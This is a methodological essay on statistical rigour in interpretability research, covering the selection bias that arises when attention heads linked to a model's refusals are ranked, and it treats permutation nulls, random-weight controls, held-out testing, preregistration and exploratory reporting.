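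Some researchers may argue that if switching off the selected heads stops the model from refusing, those heads matter, however unstable the rankings and however poor the d values used to choose them. This argument is right for one claim, which is about the effect of the selected set on prompts of a given kind. If the researcher fixes the set first and then ablates it on new prompts of that kind, the estimate of this effect is unbiased, and d values that were high by chance can't inflate it.

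The new prompts are essential because the winner's curse also inflates the largest ablation effects. Suppose removing an irrelevant head changes the logit of a refusal by a random amount, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 across prompts. If a researcher ablates 1,024 such heads on twenty prompts and the errors are independent, the largest average change will typically be about 0.15 logits. Measuring that head again on the same twenty prompts would give the same number.

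Even on new prompts, a successful ablation doesn't show that the selected heads are the ones responsible, because other selections may pass the same test. When Bayat Makou and colleagues removed a circuit from a model, accuracy on the copying task fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.44 percent for the other six. Every circuit therefore passed, even though two circuits for the same model and the same kind of prompt could have a Jaccard index below 0.4. A researcher who had found only one of these circuits could have presented its edges as the mechanism and cited the ablation as proof.

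A set of heads can pass a test as a whole even if some of them contribute nothing. If only four heads in a top 20 matter, ablating all 20 could greatly reduce refusals without showing which four were responsible. Ablating the heads one at a time helps, but it can miss heads that matter, because other heads sometimes compensate for a missing one, as Bayat Makou and colleagues note from earlier research. Testing smaller groups as well as single heads reduces this risk.

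The researcher should also ablate heads she did not select, because these may reduce refusals too, as the lower-ranked heads did in the over-refusal experiment. Without that comparison, readers can't judge whether the selected heads affect refusals more than other heads do.

Finally, the result can depend on the kind of ablation. When Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced signals with those from a corrupted prompt, edges found for one frequency band helped that band slightly but statistically significantly more than the others. This advantage nearly disappeared when they used zeros or averages instead. The choice of method mattered far more in the reverse test, which keeps the selected part of the network and replaces everything else. Keeping all outgoing connections of each selected component, instead of only the selected edges, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A researcher who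 tries several kinds of ablation and reports the one that worked has made another post hoc choice, which also needs to be tested on new prompts.

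## Testing the pipeline where there is nothing to find

A researcher can also check her selection procedure without collecting new prompts. She runs the whole procedure on a null model, a version of the data or the network built to lack the effect, and records the top head's d. If that d is typically 1.8, a top head at 1.8 in the real data is no evidence that any head is involved in refusals.

### Shuffled labels

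The cheapest null model keeps all the head scores and shuffles the labels "refused" and "complied" among the requests. Researchers in brain imaging have used such permutation tests since the 1990s, and *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (2002) is an introduction with examples. For twenty requests and 1,024 heads, the procedure is:

1. Compute d for every head with the true labels.
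2. Shuffle the labels among the twenty requests, ten of each kind. Each request keeps its own 1,024 scores.
3. Recompute d for every head and record only the largest |d|.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Take the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the threshold, and keep the heads whose |d| in step 1 exceeds it.

The scores already exist, so the model doesn't have to run again. Step 3 records the largest value because, as the brain imaging paper *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains, a set of tests produces at least one false positive exactly when its largest statistic exceeds the threshold. So if no head has a real effect, at least one head will pass in only about 5 percent of studies.

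With independent heads and normally distributed scores, the threshold depends on group size as follows:

| Prompts per group | Threshold for \|d\| | Chance that a head with a true d of 0.8 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | under 1% |
| 10 | 2.4 | under 1% |
| 30 | 1.1 | 12% |
| 50 | 0.85 | 41% |
| 100 | 0.6 | 93% |

With ten prompts per group, the test prevents most false claims but almost never detects a head with a true d of 0.8. So if no head has a measured d above 2.4, the researcher can't conclude that the model has no heads with a true d of 0.8.

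Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, used a test of this kind to find heads that help a model complete abstract patterns such as ABA. Wessel credits the method to *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). Because the prompts came in pairs, Wessel randomly flipped the sign of each pair's score 5,000 times instead of shuffling labels. In Gemma 2 2B, with ten examples in the prompt, 29 of 208 heads passed. The test compared average effects without dividing them by a standard deviation, so the heads with the most variable effects set the threshold for all the others, and a head with a small but very steady effect may fail. Using d, which does divide by the standard deviation, gives every head roughly the same chance of producing the largest value.

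### What to shuffle

Correlated heads need no separate correction, because shuffling keeps each request's full row of scores together. Two heads that rise and fall together in the real data therefore also do so in the shuffled data. If the 1,024 heads behaved like 100 independent clusters, the threshold would fall from 2.4 to about 1.9, and with 30 clusters to about 1.7. A Bonferroni cutoff for 1,024 tests would stay at 2.4.

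When several prompts share a template, the researcher has to shuffle whole templates instead of single requests. Suppose the ten refused requests are paraphrases of two templates, and the ten complied ones are paraphrases of two others. Shuffling single requests spreads each template over both groups, so differences between templates largely cancel and the threshold comes out too low. But four templates are too few for this test. She can divide them into two and two in only six ways, and swapping the groups leaves |d| unchanged, so there are three distinct results and the p-value can't fall below 1/3. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) also keeps related items together, giving all items from one scenario the same relabelling. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* recommends shuffling people instead of scans when successive scans of one person resemble each other.

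With matched pairs, the researcher can only swap the two labels within a pair. Five pairs allow 32 combinations of swaps, which give 16 distinct values of the largest |d|. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/16, or about 0.06, so five pairs cannot give a significant result at the 5 percent level.

Two groups of five unrelated prompts allow 252 labelings, which give 126 distinct absolute values of d. To pass at the 0.05 level, the true labeling must produce one of the six largest. The smallest possible p-value is 0.008, and shuffling 5,000 times can't lower it because the shuffles only repeat the same 252 labelings. Two groups of ten allow 184,756 labelings. For larger groups, a random sample of labelings is enough, and *Fast Random Permutation Tests Enable Objective Evaluation of Methods for Single-Subject fMRI* gives 10,000 as an example.

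*Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) describes permutation methods as able to control false positives exactly under weak assumptions. One of these, that the shuffled scores all come from the same distribution, can easily fail when the model's behaviour determines the groups. With 6 requests that the model refused and 54 that it complied with, a head whose scores vary more in the refused group will pass the test too often, even if the two groups have equal averages.

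A researcher can check her whole procedure by dividing requests of one kind into two arbitrary groups. *Controlling the familywise error rate in widefield optical neuroimaging of functional connectivity* did this with brain images of normal mice, so every difference it found was a false positive. Permutation tests kept the share of studies with any false positive at the intended 5 percent. With a common method based on a theoretical formula, the share was 15 percent in one version and 62 percent in another. The researcher could split twenty requests that the model complied with into two groups of ten and count how many heads her procedure selects.

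### Family-wise error and false discovery rate

The shuffled-label threshold controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of selecting even one irrelevant head. This is appropriate when a paper makes a claim about a particular head. For a shortlist, a few false positives may be acceptable, so the researcher can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of irrelevant heads among those selected.

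The usual method is that of Benjamini and Hochberg. The researcher computes a p-value for each head and sorts the heads from the smallest p-value to the largest. She then finds the last place k in the list where

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

with m the number of heads and q the acceptable share of false discoveries, and keeps every head up to that place. With 1,024 heads and q at 5 percent, the limit is 0.00005 for the first place and about 0.001 for the twentieth. The original guarantee assumes independent tests, though it also holds for some kinds of positive correlation.

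In the model where 20 heads have a true d of 0.8 and the others have a true d of 0, the family-wise threshold would detect about 8 of the 20 with fifty prompts per group. Benjamini and Hochberg's method would detect about 14, with fewer than one false positive on average. With ten prompts per group, both methods usually select no heads.

*Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* (2023) applies the method to p-values from 10,000 permutations. With five prompts against five, there are so few possible labelings that no single head's p-value can be below 0.008, so the method selects nothing unless at least 163 heads reach that minimum. The family-wise threshold avoids this problem because it needs only one p-value for the largest |d|.

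With many prompts, either kind of correction may exclude almost no heads. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) used 200 prompts, and 94 of 96 heads passed at a false discovery rate of 5 percent. Nearly every head differed at least slightly between the conditions, so significance could not identify the important ones. The paper therefore calls the correction uninformative. A researcher in that position has to compare effect sizes.

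### Repeating every choice

The shuffled analysis must repeat every choice that depended on the real data. If the researcher tried six head scores and kept the one with the largest d, she must try all six after each shuffle and record the largest |d|. In one test, the labels helped determine a classifier setting, so *Same Evidence, Different Target* selected that setting again in each of 1,000 permutations.

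In *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), four heads that ablation had identified as important all ranked among the top 38 of 192 on a score for copying text. If the ranks were random, the probability of this would be 0.0013. But the analysis could also have used two other scores or two other cutoffs. When the null model included the best result from all of these, the p-value rose tenfold to 0.013. The result still looks significant, but the calculation leaves out a fifth head that ablation had also identified, which ranked only 114th. Including that head raises the p-value for the original score and cutoff from 0.0013 to 0.006.

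A null model can also show that a statistic is biased. *Gathered, Not Admitted* compared one layer with three control layers and found that the layer's strongest head had 4.5 times the effect of the median control head. When the heads were shuffled among the layers, a random layer still scored 3.46 on the same measure, because the maximum of any group tends to be well above the median. Comparing median with median gave a ratio of 1.90, and comparing maximum with maximum gave 1.16. The paper reports the 1.90 without a p-value because its claim was about layers and it had measured only four.

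### Networks with random weights

Shuffling the labels shows what chance can produce in a trained network. A different null model keeps the prompts and labels but replaces the trained weights with random ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* begins with such a test, passing 300 film-review sentences through a randomly initialised BERT, an older language model, and averaging the internal vectors over each sentence. Several principal components, the directions in which these averages varied most, correlated with whether the review was positive at an uncorrected p < 0.05. A simple probe also predicted the label better than guessing in cross-validation.

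These two results probably have different causes. About 5 percent of unrelated components pass an uncorrected test at the 5 percent level, so a threshold based on the largest correlations under shuffled labels should remove such false positives. The probe, however, may have found real information, because a network with random weights still gives "terrible" and "wonderful" different vectors, which a classifier can learn to tell apart. Shuffled labels would not remove this result, because the words do predict the label. It would be a mistake to credit the network's training with information that was already in the text.

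The paper's Appendix A contains a test for that error. The researcher applies the whole method to the trained network and to B randomised copies, and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B+1}$$

The test is valid for any number of random networks, B. With B = 20, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and the trained network reaches it only if its statistic exceeds those of all 20 random networks. That p-value would not stay below 0.05 after correction for even two tests, so 20 networks are enough for one test of the largest |d| but not for separate tests of 1,024 heads.

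The appendix applies the test to three kinds of probe, each with 100 randomised networks. For sentiment, with 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a large margin, but none differed significantly from the randomised networks. The lack of significance doesn't show that training added nothing, and BERT's advantage over the randomised networks grew in later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers remained significant, with much smaller effect sizes.

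The third probe predicted the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia 160M. The names' initial vectors, before any layer had processed them, explained about 45 percent of the variance and beat guessing by about 100 standard deviations of the null results. For this probe, the random networks kept the trained initial vectors and randomised only the layers above. The final trained layers beat these networks by about 25 standard deviations. This is very strong evidence that the layers contribute something, but most of the apparent success came from the initial vectors. These distances aren't comparable with Cohen's d, because they depend on how much the null results vary.

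For attention scores, networks with random weights can be too different from trained ones to be useful. *BERTology Meets Biology* (2020), a study of models trained on proteins, found that its first null models never produced an attention weight above its cutoff, so it shuffled each token's attention weights instead. Heads with random weights usually spread their attention almost evenly, so they resemble one another and offer fewer chances for an extreme d than a trained model's more varied heads. A researcher who uses random networks should therefore also test with shuffled labels.

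*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* states that its framework "is not meant for exploratory work". This seems right for a ranking that only decides which heads to test next. Still, shuffling labels takes little computation, so a researcher may as well do it while exploring, if only to learn how large a d to expect by chance.

### Random circuits and random heads

Researchers can also keep the trained network and choose its components at random. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) applied this idea to six published circuits. Two were known exactly because a compiler had built the networks around them. Researchers had found the other four in trained transformers.

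Shi and colleagues used three strict tests to check whether a circuit performed as well as the full model, whether the rest of the model retained any information about the task, and whether the circuit had unnecessary edges. To test an edge, they compared the effect of removing it with the effect of removing edges they had added at random. They applied a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges.

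The two built-in circuits passed all three tests. A circuit for repeating earlier text passed the second and third, while the circuits for naming a recipient and completing a span of years failed all three. About half of the edges in the circuit for completing years could be removed without any loss of performance. The paper's results for a circuit that completes Python documentation are inconsistent. The circuit has no unnecessary edges according to the main results, but according to an appendix, fewer than half of its edges mattered significantly more than the random ones.

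Passing the second test is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a circuit passes when the test fails to detect remaining information. The test is more likely to miss that information when there is little data, and the text-repetition task had only 40 sequences. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the test misses it.

Two looser tests compared each circuit with 100 random ones. A circuit passed the first if it reproduced the full model's behaviour better than at least 90 percent of random circuits, which in practice meant beating 96 of the 100. All four discovered circuits passed, even against random circuits much larger than themselves. But a circuit found by search can easily pass against random circuits of its own size, since the best of fifty random circuits would usually pass too.

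The second test removed the circuit and checked whether this did more damage than removing a random circuit. For two tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This happened when the removed signals were replaced with signals from corrupted prompts, but not when they were replaced with zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that a circuit can't be judged by the damage from removing it alone.

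A later paper, *Refit the Probe* (2026), uses a similar comparison with more draws. It removes single directions from a model's internal vectors and compares each with 500 random directions in the same layer, which allows p-values as low as 0.002.

The equivalent for attention heads is to intervene on the same number of randomly chosen heads. Wessel took the outputs of 16 selected heads in Gemma from prompts with ten examples and inserted them into prompts with none. Accuracy on ABA patterns rose from 1 to 56 percent, compared with 0.5 percent for random heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, on prompts with one example, the selected heads raised accuracy from 59.5 to 94.5 percent, but random heads raised it too, to 66.5 percent.

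Ablating a single random set of heads can do unusually little or unusually great harm, so the researcher should draw many sets. To test 20 selected heads, she could ablate 100 random sets of 20 heads from the same layers on each of 20 new prompts, which takes 2,000 runs.

Comparing selected heads with random ones doesn't correct for selection if the comparison uses the same score as the selection. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) picked four of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small because they attended strongly to repeated words. None of 10,000 random groups of four was as selective on average, and Cohen's d between the four and the other heads was 12.3. But the top four heads would beat almost every random group even if all the scores were noise, because they are only one of about 17 million possible groups. The paper's better evidence is that the four heads passed individual tests with a Bonferroni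 correction and that a randomly initialised network had no such heads.

### Differences between the groups

Even so, one of the four heads had been misidentified. A further control in *The Anxiety of Influence* showed that it attended strongly to all earlier text, including the repeated words. The null models could not reveal this mistake because they test for effects of chance and architecture, and the head's attention was due to neither.

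A head that has a large d only because the refused requests are shorter also passes this test, since shuffling the labels breaks its link with length as well as its link with refusal. Passing is the correct result, because the groups do differ. The features that responded to phrases such as "wait" instead of reasoning would also have passed.

A network with random weights can reveal a difference in length between the groups of requests, because a head that spreads its attention evenly gives a phrase a larger share in a shorter request. This test misses differences that only a trained network responds to, such as a polite tone in the requests the model complied with. Detecting a confound with a null model also doesn't remove it from the prompts.

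If the researcher has recorded the possible confound, she can shuffle labels only among requests with the same value of it. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) did the equivalent for 21 language models, testing whether internal measures predict how well a model transfers between languages. One measure correlated with transfer at 0.84, with a p-value of 0.0001 under free shuffling but 0.41 when shuffling was restricted to models of the same family. The correlation may therefore have reflected little more than differences between families. Another measure remained significant under the restricted shuffling, with a p-value of 0.014. For refusals, the researcher could group her requests as short, medium or long and shuffle within each group, but with twenty requests, few labelings would remain.

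## Study designs that keep selection apart from measurement

Null controls can show that a top-ranked d is no larger than chance would produce, but they cannot show how large the head's true effect is. To measure that effect, the researcher needs requests that were not used to choose the head.

### From exploration to a test

A study that keeps the two apart has four steps:

1. Explore one set of prompts freely, trying any scores, spans of text and cutoffs, and keep a record of what was tried.
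2. Write down the candidate heads or the rule that picks them, the exact score, the expected direction of the difference, the test and the number of new prompts.
3. Measure the candidates once on held-out prompts built from different templates.
4. Intervene on the heads that pass, using further prompts and comparison heads.

The new prompts have to use different templates from the exploratory set, because prompts from the same template share its quirks. If most of the refused requests in the exploratory set began with "Explain how to", a head that responds to this phrase would also pass the test on a hundred new requests of the same form.

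*Copying Before Suppression* used a design of this kind to study an early stage of training when Pythia models prefer the wrong one of two names. The paper replaced the output of one head at a time on one set of prompts and kept the heads whose replacement improved two measures of the answer by any amount. It ranked these heads on a second set and froze the list. For the test, it split the remaining names and templates into two parts, one for computing replacement outputs and the other for measuring the effect. In the official 160M model, replacing 21 of the 144 heads together raised the correct name's logit by 0.80 relative to the wrong name's (95 percent interval 0.53 to 1.13). The effect in three other models was between 0.18 and 0.38, with intervals above zero.

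The frozen lists contain exactly as many heads as passed the first screen, so the ranking excluded none, and the selection depended only on the direction of small changes. This loose rule may admit irrelevant heads, but because the test used separate prompts, they could dilute the group's effect but not inflate it.

The held-out prompts were a greater limitation. Each model's 192 test items came from only three or four sentence templates. An interval based only on differences among three templates must extend 4.3 standard errors on either side of the estimate, compared with 2.3 for ten templates, so the published intervals may be too narrow. In the paper's test of the same 21 heads on another held-out set, the effect was 1.09 instead of 0.80.

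That second test also compared the selected heads with 200 control groups, in which each selected head was matched to others in the same layer with similar attention to the names and similar outputs. In the official 160M model, no control group had an effect above 0.06. In a separately trained 160M model, the selected heads had an effect of 0.319 and the strongest control group had 0.316, which is much weaker evidence that those particular heads matter.

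### What the researcher may freeze

The researcher can carry over any decision from exploration, such as a list of heads, a cutoff of 0.36 on the attention share, or a way of averaging over tokens. Luck may have influenced the decision, but a poor cutoff will produce more errors on new requests, which she can count.

She can't use the exploratory d as the expected effect, because selection has inflated it. If she based the sample size on the top head's d of 1.8, she would include only five or six requests per group.

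In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) fixed a rule for selecting heads before applying it to other models. They ranked the heads of Llama 3.1 70B by how closely their outputs resembled recordings of brain activity from people completing patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next symbol is B. They then grouped the top 20 heads by what they attended to. Nine attended mainly to the symbol that occurs only once, and seven to repeated symbols. Pinier and colleagues averaged the attention patterns in each group to make a "novelty" and a "repetition" template. They applied both templates unchanged to 16 more models and counted any head whose attention pattern correlated with a template at 0.50 or more.

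Across all 17 models, 44.4 percent of the top 20 heads matched the novelty template, compared with 46.7 percent of all heads, so finding nine novelty heads among the top 20 doesn't suggest that novelty heads are especially brain-like. Repetition heads were slightly overrepresented, at 22.6 percent of the top 20 compared with 17.5 percent of all heads. These averages include the model in which the templates were found. If its seven repetition heads were the only ones in its top 20, leaving it out would lower the 22.6 to about 21.8, so including it makes little difference. The cutoff of 0.50 is arbitrary, but the comparison is fair because the same cutoff applies to all heads.

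Removing novelty heads did less damage than removing random heads, first in Llama 3.1 70B and then on average across the larger group of models. But the random heads did not come from the same layers. When Pinier and colleagues removed 130 novelty heads and, separately, 130 repetition heads from roughly the same layers of Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy fell by 15 points without the novelty heads and by 5.5 without the repetition heads. The difference in layers may therefore explain much of the original result. Applying a frozen rule to new models protects against chance findings, but it does not remove a confound in the original comparison.

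A list of head numbers can't be carried over to another model in this way. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, followed heads that attend to the previous token through the training of four sizes of Pythia, with nine random seeds for each. The heads emerged at a similar stage in all the models, after about 2 billion tokens, but their positions varied considerably, even between seeds of the same model size. A claim about head 24 in layer 17 therefore applies to one trained model, and defining the heads by a stated criterion instead makes the claim testable in others.

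### Choosing a threshold for a purpose

A monitor's cutoff should be based on the error rates its user can tolerate. In the earlier example, attention shares averaged 0.42 for refused requests and 0.30 for the others, with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the user accepts false alarms on 5 percent of the other requests, the cutoff must be 0.30 + 1.645 × 0.15 = 0.55. The monitor then misses 80 percent of the requests the model would refuse. Keeping misses to 20 percent at the same false alarm rate would require a true d of about 2.5. The researcher can calculate this before collecting any data, and may conclude that a head with a d of 0.8 isn't worth testing for this use.

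If she can say how costly the two errors are, the best cutoff for normal scores with equal spreads is

$$c = \text{midpoint} + \frac{s}{d}\,\ln\frac{\text{cost of all false alarms}}{\text{cost of all misses}}$$

where s is the standard deviation and each cost is the cost of one error multiplied by how common that kind of request is. Suppose both kinds are equally common and a miss is ten times as costly as a false alarm. The cutoff is then 0.36 − 0.19 × 2.30, or about −0.07. Attention shares can't be negative, so the best policy is to flag every request, and the head contributes nothing.

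She should set the final cutoff on calibration data, requests she did not use to choose the head. If she uses the highest score among 19 complied requests, the false-alarm rate on new ones will average 5 percent, whatever the distribution of scores, but one calibration in twenty will give a rate above 14 percent. The tenth-highest score among 199 requests gives the same average, with only one calibration in twenty exceeding about 8 percent. She then needs a third set to measure the miss rate. If the monitor catches all of 20 new requests, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14 percent.

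For a study of how the model works, the threshold can be the smallest effect size of interest. The researcher might decide that a difference of less than 0.075 in attention share would not justify an ablation experiment. If the standard deviation is 0.15, a difference of 0.075 gives a d of 0.5.

### How many held-out prompts

To detect a true effect d with 80 percent power while testing m heads, the number of prompts in each group is approximately

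$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-0.05/2m} + z_{0.80})^2}{d^2}$$

where each z is the point on the standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left. The division by m is the Bonferroni correction. With ten preselected heads, the two z values are 2.81 and 0.84, so n is 2 × 3.65² / 0.25, or about 107. For a true d of 0.5:

| Heads tested | Significance level per head | Prompts per group |
|---|---|---|
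| 1 | 0.05 | 63 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 107 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 150 |
| 1,024 | 0.00005 | 192 |

These numbers count independent requests. If the researcher has written down the expected direction, she can use a one-sided test, which lowers the number for ten heads from 107 to 94. The 80 percent chance of confirmation applies to each head separately, so if all ten have a true d of 0.5, she will confirm about eight of them. To have an 80 percent chance of confirming all ten, she needs about 186 prompts per group if the heads' errors are independent.

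Even 107 prompts give a rough estimate of size. The 95 percent interval around an observed d of 0.5 runs from 0.23 to 0.77.

Preselection saves far more computation when the score comes from ablation. Testing ten heads on 107 prompts per group takes 2,140 runs, while testing 1,024 heads on 192 per group takes 393,216.

### Reselecting heads inside each fold

Cross-validation lets the researcher use every request for both selection and measurement, but never for both in the same round. She could divide her twenty requests into five folds, each with two that the model refused and two that it complied with. For each fold, she ranks all 1,024 heads on the other sixteen requests, picks the top one and notes which group scored higher. She then measures that head on the four requests she left out. Four are too few to estimate a standard deviation, so she can use the probability of superiority instead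 of d and average it over the folds. Requests that share a template must stay in the same fold.

Picking the head once from all twenty requests and cross-validating only its score would be circular, as it was with the brain scans.

The average over the five folds estimates how well the procedure works, not the effect of any one head. Suppose again that 20 heads have a true d of 0.8 and the rest have none. The top head from sixteen requests is one of the 20 only about 30 percent of the time. The cross-validated probability of superiority therefore averages about 0.56, although every head in the model has a true value of either 0.71 or 0.50. The five folds may have picked five different heads, so the researcher should report which head each fold picked. She can't treat the five results as independent, because any two of the rankings share most of their requests. To test the average, she can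 shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, including the selection.

In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed language models one letter at a time and asked which of two letters had appeared more often. To select heads that attend to the letters, they split the conversations into two halves, ranked the heads on one half and kept the smallest set that accounted for 90 percent of the attention to the letters. They then measured those heads on the other half, and repeated the process with the halves swapped.

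In one experiment, models played ten games in a single conversation. The selected heads' attention became slightly more concentrated, with normalised entropy falling from 0.630 in the first three games to 0.607 in the last three. The 95 percent interval for the change was narrow, at −0.0241 to −0.0229. Xue and colleagues computed it by resampling whole conversations while keeping the same heads, so they describe the uncertainty as "conditional on the selected heads and model cohort". The interval reflects how much the result for these heads would vary with other conversations, but not how much it would vary with other heads or models.

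Held-out data also can't correct a selection rule that favours one condition. Xue and colleagues compared answers given with and without written reasoning, but chose heads using only the trials with reasoning. These heads may represent answers given without reasoning less well, and adding new conversations to the study would not fix that.

### Preregistration

A researcher can prove that she fixed her plan in advance by preregistering it, which means depositing a dated copy in a public registry before she collects the data. Economists call this document a pre-analysis plan, and it may include contingencies. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (Sarfati and Vilfort, 2025) gives an example in which researchers study a deworming programme. If the first effect is significant, they plan to check whether school attendance stays higher the next year. If it is not, they plan to examine children's health.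 A plan for attention heads could similarly state that the researcher will ablate the heads that pass or, if none pass, test only the heads' combined score.

Researchers often deviate from such plans, sometimes for good reasons. In a study of sleep among the urban poor, researchers planned to use daily net savings as a main outcome, but participants made large withdrawals just before the study ended, and the researchers argued that deposits measured saving better. Sarfati and Vilfort show that ordinary confidence intervals are invalid for a result that researchers report only because of how the data turned out, even if they acted honestly. They compute intervals that account for the reason for the change, on the same principle as the conditional estimates for heads that passed a cutoff. In their reanalysis of the sleep study, the correction ranged from nothing to an economically meaningful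 change, depending on the reason and on how close the data came to the point where the researchers would not have reported the result.

Effect sizes need no correction for selection if the researcher chose the heads for reasons unrelated to the data, or from a pilot on an independent sample. A researcher who picks ten heads using exploratory requests and tests them on independent requests can therefore use ordinary intervals, adjusted only for testing ten heads.

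Preregistration is harder to verify when the data already exist, as Sarfati and Vilfort note. This is a serious problem for research on open models, because anyone can run a public model on a public set of prompts in minutes, look at the result and then register a plan. The plan's date is more convincing if the researcher writes the held-out requests afterwards, or if a colleague withholds them until the plan is public. A preregistered study can still have too few prompts, or groups that differ in length as well as in refusal.

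### When prompts are scarce

Splitting the data does reduce statistical power. Suppose ten heads have a true d of 0.5, the other 1,014 have a true d of zero, and the researcher has 192 requests per group. If she tests all 1,024 heads on the full data with a Bonferroni correction, she will find about eight of the ten. If she instead uses 85 requests per group to choose the top ten heads and tests those on the remaining 107, only about six of the real heads will reach her shortlist, and she will confirm about five.

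A single corrected test is therefore better when she has enough prompts, has fixed her score in advance and only wants to know which heads differ between the groups. Selection inflates the effect sizes only slightly here, from 0.50 to about 0.54 on average. A split is better when she wants to try several scores first, when she needs unbiased effect sizes, or when the test is an ablation she can't run on every head. A split also lets her test on new templates. If her shortlist comes from requests she has already used, the relevant comparison is between 107 new requests and 192.

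When a behaviour is rare, only one of the two groups has to be small. If the model complies with 50 of 2,500 harmful requests, comparing those 50 with all 2,450 refusals gives as much information as 98 requests in each group. A researcher who holds out half of each group for the test has the equivalent of 49 per group. If the true d is 0.5, she has about 70 percent power when she tests one head, but only 37 percent for each head when she tests ten and corrects for multiple comparisons. She should therefore test one or two heads instead of ten.

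A researcher can also run interventions on the more common behaviour, which here is refusal. If she thinks a head supports refusal, she can ablate the head on hundreds of new requests that the model refuses and count how many the model then answers. This needs no further examples of compliance. The test would not show that a weak signal from this head is why the model complies with the 50 requests.

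The first step of this protocol only requires researchers to keep a record, so it should do little to slow down discovery. Writing down a score and a list of heads takes little time. The slow part is writing a few hundred independent requests. Researchers who don't want to do that yet can still publish the exploratory ranking, provided they label it as exploratory and don't claim to have found the heads responsible.

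### Data that can't be extended

Occasionally a researcher cannot collect more data, for example when the twenty requests come from a past incident with a model that is no longer available. She then has to select and measure on the same requests, but she can select heads without using the labels. For instance, she could keep the ten heads with the highest average attention to the harmful phrase across all twenty requests. Shuffling the labels would not change this list, so she has to correct for ten tests instead of 1,024. With ten requests per group, the smallest significant |d| falls from 2.4 to about 1.4. The list may leave out important heads, and an observed effect must still be large to be significant.

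If she ranks all the heads by d anyway, she should use the shuffled-label threshold, report shrunken estimates and give a confidence set for any rank she mentions. Publishing the scores of all 1,024 heads on every request would let others combine them with later data.

She can also label an effect as a product of selection and look for a different kind of evidence. *Copying Before Suppression* did this for the head whose effect it calls "selection-conditioned". In the trained model, replacing that head's output had reduced the correct name's advantage by 2.66 logits. The paper then copied the head's trained parameters into the early version of the model that preferred the wrong name. The average preference switched to the correct name, closing 35 percent of the gap between the early and the fully trained model. Copying eight randomly chosen heads instead made the gap slightly larger. If the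 2.66 logits were just a lucky measurement, copying the head would be unlikely to change the early model this way, so the copying result is better evidence that the head matters.

### Reporting an exploratory ranking

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose that interpretability papers should say whether a claim is causal, explain what justifies it, list its assumptions, test at least one, and describe what would change if they were false. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Coders also found no such section in 30 further papers, but they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where one was unlikely to appear. The ten papers were also not a random sample, so the audit can't show how common the omission is. The proposal doesn't depend on the audit, and it suits exploratory rankings well because readers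 easily take a list of top heads as a causal claim.

For the researcher with twenty requests, a report of the ranking could read as follows, with invented results:

> This analysis is exploratory and makes no causal claim. We ranked all 1,024 heads by the absolute value of Cohen's d between ten requests that the model refused and ten that it complied with, each on a different subject. The score was the share of the last token's attention that fell on the harmful phrase. We tried two other scores and kept this one because it gave the largest d. The top head, head 5 in layer 12, had a d of 1.8, with a 95 percent interval of 0.8 to 2.8 that is not adjusted for selection. We shuffled the labels 5,000 times and repeated the choice of score each time. The largest |d| was at least 1.8 in 60 percent of the shuffles, so chance could easily explain this result. We use the ranking only to choose the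 top 20 heads for further testing. It does not show that any of them is involved in refusals, that their order is correct or that the other 1,004 heads are irrelevant. We will test the 20 heads on 120 new requests per group from other templates, using the same score and the directions listed in the appendix. This gives 80 percent power for a true d of 0.5 after correction for 20 two-sided tests.
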